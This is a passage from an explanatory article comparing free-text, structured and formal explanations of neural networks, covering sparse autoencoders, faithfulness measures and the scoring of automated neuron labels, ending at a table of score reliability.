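# Free-text, structured and formal explanations of neural networks compared

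## What is explained, and in which formats

A neural network is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions. Neural networks translate, recognise faces, write software and answer questions, but in most cases nobody can fully explain how. The field of interpretability tries to explain this, and its explanations come in very different formats. An explanation may be an English sentence about some part of the network, a diagram with labelled boxes, a short program or a proof of a theorem. The format affects how clear an explanation is to its readers, how short it can be and how accurately it describes the network, and an explanation that does well on one of these may do poorly on another.

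In *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, points out that it knows the mathematics of a trained network exactly, since each neuron does simple sums. But it has no explanation of why those sums result in the behaviour that people see.

### Neurons, layers and attention heads

An artificial neuron multiplies each number in a list of inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network does better at its task. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally, vary with the input. A neuron's activation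 is a single number, and a layer's activation is a list of these numbers, often thousands long, which can also be seen as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each token in a transformer has its own list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. Blocks of ordinary neurons, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), process each token separately, while attention heads carry information from one token to another.

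Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, write the core of an attention head as a table of weights:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ)

Q holds a list of numbers for each token, called its query, and K holds another, called its key. The head multiplies every query with every key, divides each result by the square root of dₖ, the number of entries in a key, and applies softmax, which turns each row into positive shares that sum to one. For a text of n tokens, the resulting attention matrix A has n rows and n columns, and the entry in row i and column j is token j's share of what the head passes on to token i. Some heads follow a recognisable rule. In GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, for example, a substantial fraction of the heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text.

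### Features and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons proved hard to explain individually, though a single neuron seems the obvious thing to explain first. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The leading theory was superposition, which holds that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so each concept corresponds to a particular mixture of many neurons. Such a mixture is a direction in activation space, and the directions for different concepts overlap a little. A feature is a direction that responds to some pattern in the input.

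A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train in order to find such directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model of that year. Let x be the activation halfway through the model for one token. The autoencoder computes a strength for each feature i,

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ),

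and then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions dᵢ,

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Training looks for the values of e, c, d and b that make the following quantity small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction. The sum after it penalises using many features at once, so the strengths are "sparse", meaning that most are zero for any given token. The constant λ sets the balance between the two penalties. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could reduce the second penalty without making the strengths any sparser, by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening all the directions to match.

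The largest of these autoencoders had about 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The features may therefore leave up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Other sets of features are also possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two patterns always occur together in the data, no training of this sort can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, also regard features as underdetermined and recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis.

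More recent work has again strengthened the case for neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as autoencoder features do. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, but adds that the figure depends on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single thing. The choice between neurons and features matters little for a comparison of formats, because labels for both are the same sort of text.

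A label can describe what activates a unit or what the unit does once active, and the difference matters. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats a feature as a pair of directions: eᵢ determines when the feature becomes active, and dᵢ determines what it then adds to the residual stream. Most labels describe only when the feature becomes active. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that pushes a model towards the word "John" in two unrelated settings: prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and prompts asking who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The automatic label for what activates that neuron does not include the name John.

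### Four things to explain

Hu and colleagues advise researchers to define the target of an explanation precisely enough to tell what kind of organisation the explanation must capture. The target may be a component, such as a neuron, a feature or an attention head. For example, the statement "this feature fires on clock times followed by p.m." covers every possible input, but only a tiny part of the model.

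An explanation can also target a single activation. Suppose we give a language model the sentence "The train leaves at 8:30 p.m." and stop the computation halfway through the layers. The activation at the last token is a list of several thousand numbers, and the explanation describes what information they hold at that place in the network for that input.

People affected by a model will more often ask about a single decision. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) uses an invented example in which a network judges film reviews and gives the correct label, negative, a probability of only 0.18 for "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". An explanation might highlight the word "handsome" or describe the mixture of praise and complaint in a sentence. The paper calls explanations of a single case local and explanations of the entire model global.

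Global explanations have the largest scope, because they cover the behaviour of a whole model. Madsen and colleagues remark that printing all the weights is also a global explanation, arguably the least abstract one possible. Such a printout would be accurate, but readers would understand the network little better than before.

A correct explanation of one target does not explain the others. For example, the label for the "p.m." feature can be correct even if the feature played no part in a particular decision, because later layers may not use information that an activation is known to contain.

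### Three formats and one small example

Free-text, structured and formal explanations differ in how much of their meaning the reader must judge. A free-text explanation is ordinary prose, and the reader judges what its terms cover. A structured explanation uses a fixed notation with a grammar that determines how the parts combine, but the reader must still judge what some of the terms cover. In a formal explanation, such as a program, a formula or a proof, rules that a machine can apply without judgement determine the whole meaning.

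In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied a GPT-2 feature that fires on times followed by "p.m.". A language model had labeled it in prose as "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format", but one participant in their user study took this to mean any time in the evening and wrote example phrases without the "p.m.".

Their structured version is a pattern:

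`[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`

The pattern stands for any expression in the category of times, directly followed by the string "p.m.". All the participants who saw it put "p.m." into their phrases. The grammar specifies that both parts must be present and in what order, but not whether "half past eight" or "20:30" belongs to the category of times. The string is also slightly ambiguous, because Boggust and colleagues left open whether such a symbol covers variants with capital letters.

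A formal version could be a few lines of Python:

```python
import re

CLOCK = re.compile(r"(1[0-2]|[1-9])(:[0-5][0-9])? p\.m\.")

def fires(text):
    return CLOCK.search(text) is not None
```

The expression in the middle matches an hour from 1 to 12, optional minutes after a colon, a space, and the characters "p.m.". One can now prove that any text for which `fires(text)` is true contains "p.m.", even if nobody has tried that text. The function returns true only if some part of the text matches the expression, and every match ends in "p.m.".

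This exactness has some awkward results. The function returns false for "eight p.m." and "8:30 P.M.", but true for "45 p.m.", because that text contains "5 p.m.". A reader may think these answers are silly but cannot dispute that the function returns them.

The theorem, however, is about the function, not GPT-2. To explain the feature, someone must add a claim linking it to the function, for instance that the feature's activation exceeds a certain threshold on exactly those texts for which the function returns true. One can test that claim on a sample of texts or try to derive it from the weights, which is far harder. The claim may well be false. Stating an explanation formally makes its meaning precise but doesn't guarantee that it is true of the network.

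### Borderline cases

The formats form a scale, and much current work falls between the clear cases. In some graphs, for example, the boxes are features and the arrows show how strongly one feature influences another. A machine can calculate with the arrows if each carries a number, but the labels in the boxes are usually prose, so the graph as a whole is structured. Writing the labels is also the laborious part, and Boggust and colleagues note that recent work on such graphs still needed skilled people to relabel the features. Without any labels the graph would be formal, but few readers could use it.

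Programs that call a language model are harder to place. *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024) builds decision rules from modules, each of which is a plain-English prompt to a language model. *SCOPE* (2026), a system that turns written policies into programs, similarly uses Python code to select passages, ask a language model questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and combine the answers into a verdict. Neither system explains the inside of a network, but an explanation of a network could take the same form. It would belong with the structured explanations rather than the formal ones because, although it would run entirely on a machine, it would still depend on judgement, by a model instead of a human reader. In *SCOPE*, weaker models lead to programs with more questions, so the text of the program is fitted to the model that reads it,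 much as prose is fitted to its reader. Specifying one exact model with no randomness would fix the meaning, but the full explanation would then include all of that model's weights.

Hayes and colleagues describe attention heads with programs, which are closer to the formal end. They describe executable programs as "both human-readable and formally verifiable", which is right for a program that only compares positions and characters. But their programs may also use spaCy and NLTK, two software libraries for analysing language. A program that uses spaCy to identify verbs still computes a definite answer, but any proof about the program would have to cover spaCy's analysis too.

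### Format, method and test

An explanation's format is separate from the method that produces it and the test that evaluates it. Madsen and colleagues capture part of this distinction in a table whose rows give the form of communication and whose columns give the information used to make the explanation. Experiments often vary format and method together. Boggust and colleagues compared their patterns with prose labels, using the same language model to write the descriptions and to score them. This comes close to varying only the format, but the model received a feature's 10 strongest examples when it wrote a pattern and 20 or 5 when it wrote prose, depending on the prose method, so some of any difference in scores could come from the method.

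The method of choosing explanations can greatly affect how well they score, even when the format stays the same. Hayes and colleagues had a language model write a Python program for each attention head, and scored the overlap between the program's attention matrix and the real one from 0 to 1. When they then gave each head the best program from the whole collection, including programs written for other heads, the mean overlap rose by 0.15 for GPT-2 and by 0.39 for TinyLlama, a model with about a billion weights.

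Tests can also be applied across formats more easily than some researchers allow. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that without a formal framework, nobody can objectively verify, compare or combine such explanations. Hayes and colleagues add that, unlike a program, a prose description cannot replace a network's own computations.

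In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used research agents, which are language models that run experiments, to write prose descriptions of neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. A model also used the description to estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token, and these estimates reversed 73% of the restorable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

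So prose explanations can be tested causally. In that test, however, a particular model converts the prose into numbers that are then inserted into the network, and another model might produce different numbers. The score therefore depends on both the description and the model that interprets it, whereas a program used in place of the description would not need a model to interpret it.

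## Clarity, compactness and faithfulness defined

A prose description of a neuron can do badly in a test because the model that reads it misinterprets it, because the description is too brief to be informative, or because it is wrong about the neuron. Distinguishing these failures requires separate definitions of clarity, compactness and faithfulness.

### Clarity and fluency

Clarity is the degree to which intended readers take the same, correct meaning from an explanation. The correct meaning is the one the writer intended or, in a formal explanation, the one that the rules of the notation determine. A clear explanation can still be false of the network. For example, "This neuron fires on the letter q" is clear even if the neuron fires on commas instead.

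Fluency is how smoothly a text reads, and it does not guarantee clarity. The prose label for GPT-2's "p.m." feature was fluent but misled one participant, whereas everyone who saw the much less fluent pattern got the "p.m." right. Exact notation does not guarantee clarity either. The Python function has only one possible meaning, but a reader can still misunderstand it by not expecting it to accept "45 p.m."

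Highlights, the simplest-looking explanations, mark the words in an input that mattered to a decision. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that a highlight is ambiguous. It could mean that the decision depends on the marked words, or that the marked words would have been enough without the rest, and one of these can be true when the other is false. A sentence of prose beside the highlight would make clear which is meant.

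### Compactness and vagueness

Compactness is the length of an explanation relative to what its reader already knows. A vague label is often short because it leaves out detail. "Something to do with time" takes fewer words than "clock times followed by p.m.", but it would fit a feature for weekdays or for the word "soon" equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, measure this difference by precision, the average log-probability that the data would have if the explanation were true. Suppose a label leaves 512 phrases equally likely as the feature's next strong example. Each has probability 1/512, so the precision is log₂(1/512) = −9 bits. A label that leaves only four phrases has a precision of −2 bits, and the seven-bit gain may well justify a few extra words.

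Gauderis and colleagues combine brevity and accuracy in one sum:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections

The corrections are the information a reader needs, beyond the explanation, to recover what the network really does. A vague label makes the explanation slightly shorter but the corrections longer. Gauderis and colleagues measure faithfulness by the length of the corrections. They look for the shortest explanation whose corrections stay below a limit set by the user, rather than simply minimising the combined length of the two.

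The length of an explanation has to be defined relative to a reader, because anyone can shorten an explanation to a single word by inventing a word for its content. One could define "zorb" as the complete list of GPT-2's weights and then explain GPT-2 as "a zorb". That explanation is short only for a reader who already has the list, because anyone else also needs the definition. Likewise, a reader who doesn't know the Golden Gate Bridge needs a paragraph of description in place of its name, and a program that calls spaCy is short only if the reader has that library. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore write the length as |E|_B, the number of bits it takes to state the explanation E given the background theory B.

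They also list two other measures of simplicity, the number of entities an explanation assumes and its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces it), and warn that the measures can rank explanations differently. Counting entities is the least reliable, since a zorb would count as one entity. A short text is also not necessarily easy to understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by the same two authors, gives the example of a zip file, which is smaller than the original but hardly easier to understand.

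### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a short opinion piece, is the usual source for the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. It defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. For instance, a text generator trained on explanations that people have written will produce convincing explanations whether or not the model reasons that way. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on it to assess a prediction that someone will reoffend.

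"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) concludes that a test of faithfulness should not include human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who could tell whether the explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

Measurements also show that one method's explanations can be more plausible than another's but less faithful. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) tested several ways of ranking the words in a text by their importance to a network's answer. It measured plausibility by comparing the rankings with passages that human annotators had marked. For faithfulness, it deleted the top-ranked words and recorded how far the network's confidence in its answer fell, averaged over deletions of between 1% and 50% of the text. On film reviews, rankings by attention weight agreed best with the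 annotators, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered texts. But deleting LIME's top-ranked words lowered the network's confidence by 0.187, compared with 0.129 for the words with the most attention.

### Behaviour and mechanism

Jacovi and Goldberg's definition is about reasoning, but many tests consider only outputs. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness to the extent that it is true of what the network outputs, and mechanistic faithfulness to the extent that it is true of the steps by which the network gets there. Both of the following programs add up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

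```python
def by_steps(n):
    total = 0
    for k in range(1, n + 1):
        total += k
    return total

def by_formula(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

Both programs return the same result for every whole number n ≥ 0. They return 0 for n = 0, and going from n − 1 to n raises both results by n, because n(n + 1)/2 − (n − 1)n/2 = n. But their steps differ. For n = 4, `by_steps` goes through the running totals 1, 3, 6 and 10, while `by_formula` computes 5, then 20, then 10. A reader can use the explanation "it adds the numbers one at a time" to predict either program's output correctly, but the explanation is true only of `by_steps`.

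Comparing outputs over these numbers could not reveal the mistake. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the same argument about models of natural phenomena, and adds that models in machine learning commonly track their targets through a different structure. The two programs are a counterexample to an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found in many evaluation methods, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.

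A definition of mechanistic faithfulness has to mention intermediate steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines an explanation that is itself an algorithm as faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer, over a stated range of inputs. Gauderis and colleagues doubt that layers are the right units, since engineers can often spread the same computation over more or fewer layers. They instead require that a reader be able to reconstruct what each component does from the explanation, to within a chosen tolerance. An explanation that covers every component exactly is also behaviourally faithful, because the components together determine the network's behaviour, but an explanation can be behaviourally faithful without describing the mechanism completely and exactly.

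Language models that explain their own answers raise the same problem. According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a model could pass every behavioural test of its explanation even if it wrote the explanation without drawing on the real cause of its answer. Looking inside the network helps but can also mislead. The paper cites earlier work in which researchers changed some activations and the output changed as expected, but through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant, so the experiment seemed to confirm a false claim about the network.

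### Errors and omissions

An explanation can mislead even if every statement in it is true. For example, "This neuron responds to cat faces" was true of a neuron that also responded to the fronts of cars. A fully faithful explanation must therefore contain no errors and leave out nothing important.

What matters in an explanation depends on its use. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation only approximates the model, so the two will always differ on some inputs, and critics can refute any method by finding one such input. They recommend measuring faithfulness by degree instead of demanding perfection. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or for one group of similar inputs but not for others.

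For highlights, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores that have become standard. Let s(x) be the probability that the network gives to its chosen answer for the input x, and let R be the highlighted words:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the network relied on the highlighted words. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is better, because it means the network gives nearly the same answer from the highlighted words alone.

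Either score can reveal that a highlight omits a relevant word, depending on how the network combines the words, so the two scores don't separate omissions from errors. Suppose a network rejects a review with certainty if it contains "dull" or "tedious", and otherwise accepts it with certainty. The review contains both words, and the highlight marks only "dull". Sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible value. Comprehensiveness is also 1 − 1 = 0, which is as bad as if "dull" had played no part, so only comprehensiveness reveals the omission. Now suppose the network rejects a review only if both words are present. The same highlight gets 1 − 0 = 1 on both scores, which is the best possible comprehensiveness but the worst possible sufficiency, so only sufficiency reveals the omission.

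Simply highlighting the whole text gives a perfect sufficiency score of 0 and usually a high comprehensiveness score, so a comparison is fair only between highlights of similar length. When DeYoung and colleagues turned a ranking of words into a single highlight, they kept as many words as human annotators had marked on average.

### Four hard cases

A printout of all the weights is complete and as faithful as an explanation can be, in both behaviour and mechanism, but it is neither compact nor clear. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, contrast the millions of weights in an image classifier with the code that defines and trains it, which is fewer than 100 lines long and easy for students to understand. But that code explains how the network came about. It produces these particular weights only when combined with the training data, so it is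 a short description of the finished network only for someone who already has the data.

A lookup table that lists the network's output for every input has perfect behavioural faithfulness but contains no information about the mechanism. Lillicrap and Kording note that tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to play without ever losing. Those rules would explain an unbeatable tic-tac-toe network far more compactly than a table of its moves, but they might be unfaithful, since two unbeatable players can choose different moves in the same position. A full table can't be built for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens.

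"The network computes a mathematical function" is clear, short and true, but it is useless because it fits every network equally well. Gauderis and colleagues give a description of this kind as their example of one that is valid but trivial. Such a description would pass a test that only counted false statements. Its precision is as low as it could be, and the corrections would have to contain everything there is to know about the particular network. Requiring that a reader be able to reconstruct each component rules it out.

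An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the network's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more often and make better decisions. The highlights have what *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls utility, because they help users achieve their goals, but they don't show how the network reached its answers.

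The story that `by_formula` adds numbers one at a time is harder to dismiss, because it predicts the right output for every n from zero upwards. For n = −3, however, `by_steps` has nothing to add and returns 0, while `by_formula` returns 3, so anyone who believed the story would predict the wrong output. A false account of a mechanism may do no harm as long as the inputs stay within the range where people tested it and nobody modifies the program, and for some purposes that is good enough.

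### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

Even researchers who agree to test only behaviour have many measures to choose from. Shanklin and colleagues reconstructed eight of them, all for highlights or for lists of importance scores, from a single formula that they call the faithfulness functional:

Faith(e) = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, and the distribution ν determines which altered inputs the evaluator tries on the network. For each altered input, the rule ℓ assigns a number to how well the network's response agrees with the explanation. The aggregation 𝒜, usually an average, combines these numbers into one score. Sufficiency uses a single altered input, the original reduced to its highlighted words, and ℓ is the change in the network's score, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Comprehensiveness uses the input without those words. A third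 measure, infidelity, applies to importance scores. It uses them to predict the effects of random changes to the input and averages the squared errors of the predictions.

Shanklin and colleagues prove with a small example that these measures can contradict each other. A network has four input features, all switched on, and gives its answer a probability of 1.00. With only features 2 and 3 on, the probability is 0.35. It is 0.30 with only 3 and 4, 0.25 with only 1 and 4, and 0.05 with only 1 and 2. Two explanations of equal length then score as follows:

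| Highlighted features | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1.00 − 0.35 = 0.65 | 1.00 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 1.00 − 0.05 = 0.95 |

Features 2 and 3 are the better explanation by sufficiency, and features 3 and 4 by comprehensiveness. Switching off features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the probability by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 respectively. If the evaluator measures infidelity using only these single changes, a list of the four numbers is a perfect explanation. But its top two features, 1 and 2, would do worse than either highlight in the table on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

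Some researchers have concluded from such conflicts that the measures are too unreliable to use in practice. Shanklin and colleagues disagree. The example supports them, because nothing in it is uncertain or badly measured, and each measure is correct about the property it measures. They see faithfulness as a requirement that leaves some choices open, which have to be made according to how the explanation will be used.

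They illustrate this with the reasons that US lenders must give rejected credit applicants. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed dividing the difference between the applicant's risk score and an approved applicant's among the factors involved, and naming the factors with the largest shares. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only in combination, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 to each of the combined factors, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the combined factors would lower the score by the full 4. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

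The functional covers only tests that alter a network's inputs and observe its outputs. Researchers face much the same choices when they test claims about mechanism by intervening on activations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, and leaves evaluators to decide case by case how to measure the similarity between the explanation's states and the network's, which interventions to try and how often, and how to summarise the results. An evaluator can therefore reverse the ranking of two programs that explain the same attention head just by changing the interventions.

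## Free-text descriptions and whether they predict the network

Researchers cannot run a prose label as a program, so they test it by having a reader, usually another language model, use it to predict the network's behavior. The score depends on the label, the reader and the texts used in the test, and the choice of texts matters more than one might expect.

### Labelling and simulating a neuron

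Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the standard procedure in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2.

The researchers run the network on a large collection of texts, record the neuron's activation on every token, and keep the excerpts with the highest activations. They give a few of these to a language model, called the explainer, as a list of tokens with an activation beside each one. In the version that Boggust and colleagues compared with their patterns, the explainer receives the five excerpts with the highest activations and writes the label by completing the sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find".

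The evaluator, also a language model, then gets the label and some excerpts without their activations, and guesses the activation on every token. This step is the simulation. The original method used ten excerpts per neuron, five with very high activations and five random ones. If aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ the simulated one, and ā and s̄ their averages, the label's score is the correlation

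r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² )

A score of 1 means that the guesses rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Suppose a unit that fires on "p.m." times has these activations on a sentence of six tokens, and that two different labels lead the evaluator to these guesses:

| | The | train | leaves | at | 8:30 | p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
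| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Guess from "clock times followed by p.m." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Guess from "travel and timetables" | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Every row averages 2, so the real activations differ from their average by −2, −2, −2, −2, 2 and 6, and the squares of these differences add up to 56. For the "p.m." label, the squared differences add up to 48, and so do their products with the real differences, so r = 48/√(56 · 48) ≈ 0.93. For the travel label, both sums are 12, so r = 12/√(56 · 12) ≈ 0.46.

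The label "times of day" is too broad, but it would probably lead to the same guesses as "clock times followed by p.m." and therefore the same score of 0.93. Every time in the sentence is followed by "p.m.", so the sentence can't distinguish the two labels, but a text containing "half past eight" could.

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of GPT-4's labels scored poorly, although more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, and that people wrote better ones. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the labels, and when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label using the neuron's activations on them.

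### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

*Open source automated interpretability for sparse autoencoder features* (2024), by the research group EleutherAI, proposes several scores that take less compute. It uses a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't" to illustrate the two ways a label can fail. The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. A broad label has high recall, meaning it fits most of the texts on which the feature fires, but low precision, meaning the feature fires on few of the texts the label fits. A narrow label has high precision and low recall. Precision here is different from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's precision, which is a log-probability.

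For the detection score, the evaluator reads whole texts and picks out those on which the feature should fire. EleutherAI used 50 texts on which each feature fired, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random texts on which it did not. The score averages the evaluator's accuracy on the two groups. Suppose half of the 50 texts contain "don't stop" and half "won't stop". An evaluator that applies the narrow label strictly gets half of the 50 and all 20 random texts right, for a score of 75%. With the broad label, it gets all 50 right and probably all the random texts too, because few of them contain "stop". The broad label therefore scores close to 100%, although it is just as wrong as the narrow one.

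Fuzzing is detection at the level of tokens. The evaluator sees texts on which the feature fires, with some tokens marked, and judges whether the right tokens are marked. In generation scoring, a model writes texts that fit the label, and the score is the share on which the feature fires. The broad label does badly here because a text about a bus stop fits it but does not activate the feature. The narrow label gets a perfect score because the feature fires on every "don't stop" and none of the texts contain "won't".

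All of these scores concern what activates a unit. EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on assorted function words and punctuation but makes the model more likely to write "she" and "her" next. The label "promotes female pronouns" is correct but would fail detection. Steering scores can handle such cases. Boggust and colleagues used one in which the network continues random texts once with the feature strengthened and once with it switched off, and the evaluator judges whether the label fits the continuations.

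| Score | What the model does with the label | If the label is too broad | If the label is too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Guesses the activation on each token | Little change unless the texts include near misses | Score falls |
| Detection | Picks out the texts on which the unit fires | Little change unless the texts include near misses | Score falls |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the right tokens are marked | Score falls if the label also fits wrongly marked tokens | Score falls |
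| Generation | Writes texts that fit the label | Score falls | No change |
| Steering | Compares the label with steered texts | Score falls if the label also fits ordinary texts | Score falls if steering has wider effects |

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) confirmed the weakness of random test texts by deliberately adding errors to the record of which texts fit a concept. Some of these errors were wrong matches, which imitate a label that is too broad. When they were added, the correlation over all the data fell at least 99% of the time. But the correlation over a mixture of top and random texts, which Bills and colleagues used, fell only 48% to 51% of the time in four settings and about 94% of the time in two others. The problem therefore lies mainly in how the texts are sampled, and correlation itself is a sensible measure.

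EleutherAI suggests taking near misses from features with similar directions in activation space. Its results also suggest that showing the explainer only the strongest examples is a common cause of overly narrow labels. Labels written from examples across the whole activation range did better. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) gives another reason to look beyond the strongest examples. It found that a neuron's effect on the output is spread quite evenly over all inputs. The paper replaces the label with a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 1 × pet, which predicts an activation of 4 for a pet dog and 1 for a pet cat.

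### What happened to the best labels of 2023

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of GPT-4's neuron labels, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 (the top 0.6%) that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired where the label implied it would. They also searched a large collection of text for places where the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label fit them.

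The labels had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. For instance, the neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Randomly paired labels and neurons scored 0, so the labels carried some information. But among these 300, the original score was a poor guide to quality, with a correlation of −0.1 with F1.

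Huang and colleagues explain the discrepancy with the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label covers is wrong. The original score could reveal this error only if at least one of its five random excerpts contained "2001". If a share p of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p when p is small. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the test would miss the error 99.5% of the time.

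Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labelled neurons affect the model's answers as their labels suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model continues with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its value with the one it has in "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They found no single neuron for which this worked, so they swapped many neurons at once, choosing those whose labels best matched a concept such as numbers, verbs or places. In most tasks, with numbers as the exception, this changed the answer about as often as swapping randomly chosen neurons. Swapping neurons whose activations closely followed the relevant tokens changed the answer far more often. The network therefore had neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels did not identify them well.

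The wording was also often unclear. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contained the phrase "related to", and one read "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves open whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. Huang and colleagues concluded that a programming language might be a better medium.

Neuron labels have improved since 2023. The labels written by Tigges and colleagues' research agents did well on a causal test of the kind that the 2023 labels failed. They also had high accuracy at distinguishing passages where the neuron fires from random text, but this result is less informative because a label that is much too broad can also do well at it.

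### How much the scores depend on the pipeline

A label's score also depends on many small decisions by the researchers. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much. They scored labels for sparse autoencoder features in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one thing at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the explainer model or the wording of the label. For each change they computed the intraclass correlation,

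ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

An ICC near 1 means that a feature keeps its score when the researchers change the pipeline, so that differences in score reflect differences between features. They regard values below 0.5 as poor. Estimates can come out slightly negative when there is no consistency at all. The results for Apertus-8B were:

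| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Explainer model | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

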